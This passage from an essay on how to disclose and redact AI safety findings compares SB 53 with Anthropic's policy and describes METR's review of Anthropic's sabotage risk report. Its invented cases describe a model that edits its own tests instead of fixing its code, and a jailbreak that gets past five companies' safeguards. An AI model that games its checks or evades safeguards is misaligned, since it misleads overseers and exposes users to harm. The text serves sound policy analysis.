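The paper acknowledges several differences between the fields. If a model repeats private training data, the flaw affects the developer, the data's owner and the people the data describes, and they may disagree about whom to tell. Publishing the measures used to train or judge a model can also make them easier to game. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this in security research, but the hijacker profiles that early US rules kept secret are a close one. A developer can similarly publish what a test measures and keep some of the questions secret.

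The analogy is weakest on misuse. Hall and colleagues compare AI with encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, though they call the parallel limited. These tools help criminals but also protect dissidents and journalists. The comparison is fair for a generally useful model, but not for a transcript of a model helping someone build a weapon, which would protect very few people.

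They give only a short paragraph to Sam Marks, who drew on Jeff Kaufman's comparison of norms in biosecurity and cybersecurity to ask whether AI is more like biosecurity, mainly because the flaws in both are hard to fix. Marks's comparison deserves more weight for dangerous-capability results. For filters on hosted models, which developers can change quickly, computer security is still the better guide.

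### Rules on redacting AI safety documents

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law allows them to redact these documents. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own rules, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
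|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws | Legal duties, including contracts; confidential business information; public safety; privacy; possibly others |
| What readers learn | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows | That each redaction exists and, where possible, a brief reason |
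| Who keeps or sees the original | The developer must keep it for five years | At least 200 employees see it, as do outside reviewers in some cases |

Anthropic's grounds for redaction are broader than SB 53's. A company that can redact anything covered by a contract could sign a confidentiality agreement with a supplier and later cite it as a reason for secrecy. SB 53 does not list contracts as a ground, so a developer would have to show that the information was a trade secret or met another of the law's grounds.

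Neither set of rules requires a company to name the person responsible for a redaction or set a date for reviewing it. SB 53 also does not require an outsider to compare the redacted version with the original. It does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a redaction that made the remaining text misleading. Keeping the original for five years would help an investigator prove that the redaction had this effect.

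Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents, so it does not cover the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Martinez worries about trade secrets and developers' confidentiality agreements with other companies. But the state has exempted these summaries from its public records law, so officials can read details that the public cannot.

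Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's chief executive, safety officer, board or the trust that helps oversee it can decide that a report meets this description.

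If the model was less capable, the public could therefore receive a report too heavily redacted to judge, with no outside review. The trust can ask for a review then, and employees who have seen the unredacted version can object. Anthropic has also commissioned reviews that its policy did not require. Still, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is right that the reports are valuable but largely rely on self-reporting.

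Other developers also publish safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) released one in May that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code. Readers can still learn little from a framework that is entirely public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework, since rewritten in 2026, scored highest at 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments.

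### Sharing safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, want developers to write and share safety cases for their most advanced models. They accept that the safety cases may not be fully public, and that their length and technical detail could make it hard for outsiders to check a regulator's work. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

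Their sketch of a safety case defines an unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in 10 million that a model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. No record of past use could show that the risk is below that threshold. Outsiders would therefore have to judge the argument, so a redacted version should keep every claim in it, as with the chemical plant's overflow argument. The sketch also lists a report on the model's capability tests, including the methods, results and the script that runs the tests. A developer could publish the methods and results but show the script only to reviewers, because it might help someone misuse the model or train another model to pass the tests.

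Buhl and colleagues also note that critics warn safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Redaction worsens this problem if readers cannot tell which claims an independent reviewer has checked.

### METR's review of Anthropic's redactions

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that it was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on four things:

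- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether the stated reasons were good ones
- whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic's general reasons were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that Anthropic had not quietly changed other passages.

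The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computation Anthropic had effectively used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed these facts to judge how capable the models were and whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing material. The final report left out the estimates but disclosed that Anthropic had shared this information with METR, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing and who had seen it.

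METR's questions were at least as useful as its check of the redactions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have discovered this by comparing the two versions, because Anthropic had not known it.

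The review was limited because METR interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers and could not directly verify the computation estimates. METR also signed a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic review its text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, but a company with that power might discourage a reviewer from including an awkward detail. Sato, who works at METR, has listed what METR left out of another report after a similar review by OpenAI, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato said the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Publishing such a list is good practice because it lets readers see how the company's review changed the report.

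Anthropic continued the arrangement in 2026, when it gave METR an unredacted report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. That version included five passages that the public could not read, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026).

### A decision procedure

Someone deciding how to publish a finding can ask four questions about each fact in it.

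1. Who can act on it? If the finder can list these people, a private message may reach them all, as Schneider could have reached the owners of its safety controllers. Publication is the only way to reach people who do not know they are affected.
2. How soon can they act? Changing a filter on a hosted model may take days, retraining the model may take months, and some downloaded copies will never change. The publication date should depend on the slowest group that will actually respond.
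3. How likely is rediscovery before then? A precise figure is rarely available, so the finder should try a low rate and a high one. If both lead to the same decision, the uncertainty does not matter.
4. What will others fail to learn if the finder withholds it? The finder should name a mistake that somebody could make, such as treating an attack on a safety controller as an equipment fault.

If a finding is of little use to attackers, the finder should publish it promptly. If it would help both attackers and defenders, the finder should tell everyone who can fix the problem, set a publication date, and immediately release any advice that is safe to share. If it would mostly help attackers and very few people can act on it, the finder can withhold it without setting a publication date, but should show it to an independent reviewer and set a date to reconsider the decision.

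A company should not be the only judge of its own findings, because commercial interests can affect its answers to all four questions. The following invented cases show how the procedure works.

### A model that cheats on its tests

A developer discovers that a model in training has learned to edit the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code, and that the habit spreads to other tasks. Every company that trains models in a similar way can search its own training records for edited tests, probably within weeks. Others are likely to rediscover the problem because they use similar methods, but an attacker gains almost nothing from the finding. If the developer stays silent, another company may release a model with the same habit and mistake its high test scores for skill.

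The developer should publish within a few weeks. It should describe the habit, how often the habit appeared and the check that exposed it. It can leave out the rest of its training method.

The best argument against this result is that other companies would learn how to detect the habit but perhaps not how to prevent it, because the cause may lie in the part of the training method that the developer wants to keep secret. An independent reviewer could reduce this problem by reading the full method and publishing the cause in general terms. Even without a reviewer, a company that finds edited tests in its records can start its own search for the cause.

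### A jailbreak that works on five companies' models

A researcher finds a wording that gets past the safeguards of five companies' models. It also works on a model that anyone can download. Each company needs 10 days to change its filters.

Suppose she tells the companies one at a time, moving on to the next after each fix. They finish on days 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If attackers work out the method from the first fix, the other four companies are exposed for 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, or 100 company-days in total. If she tells all five on day 0, they all finish on day 10.

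Telling five companies at once increases the risk of an early leak. If each has a 5% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%. The worst leak would expose all five companies for 10 days, or 50 company-days, so the expected exposure from a leak is at most about 11 company-days. She should therefore tell them all at once.

She should also set a publication date, perhaps day 30, because many people look for jailbreaks and somebody else may well find this one. On day 0, without describing the method, she can warn the public not to rely on a model's refusals as the only protection. A shop that lets a model approve refunds could then require a person to approve large ones. On day 30 she can describe the method and report how each company's model performed in repeated tests. If the most effective wording still works, she can share it only with reviewers.

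The hardest objection to answer is that the fix may never be complete. The companies might block the researcher's exact wording while close variations still work, and attackers could use her description to look for them. The downloaded model would also remain exposed. If rediscovery were unlikely, this would be a good reason to wait much longer. If it is likely, waiting mainly keeps the businesses that use these models from learning that they need other protections. The researcher cannot be sure how likely rediscovery is, so she should shorten the delay if she sees signs that others have found the method.

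### A model that helps novices in a laboratory

A developer tests an unreleased model on a laboratory step that biosecurity specialists consider a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Of 100 novices who use the model, 40 complete the step, compared with 15 of another 100 who use only the internet. The developer can add filters or delay the release. Governments can prepare, and other developers can run similar tests, but the public can do very little with the laboratory details.

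Anyone with access to a similar model could ask it the same questions, but a novice would not know which answers were right without seeing the study's records. People are therefore much more likely to rediscover the general danger than a reliable set of instructions.

The developer should publish the two success rates, the number of participants and a general description of the task before it releases the model. Otherwise, other companies might release equally capable models without testing them. The developer should give the questions, transcripts and laboratory methods only to suitable government specialists and independent reviewers. These details need no automatic publication date, but someone outside the company should review every year whether to keep withholding them.

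Critics could reasonably object that this asks the public to trust a company about its own product. The company might exaggerate the danger to make its model seem impressive, or design an easy test to make it seem safe. University of Michigan researchers could challenge a claim about St. Jude's defibrillators within days because Muddy Waters had published a screenshot for them to reproduce, but outside scientists could not do that here. A reviewer with full access could check the work and publish a verdict, as METR did, but would also need the biological expertise to recognise a bad test. The developer should name the reviewers and let them publish their disagreements, though most readers will still be unable to settle them.
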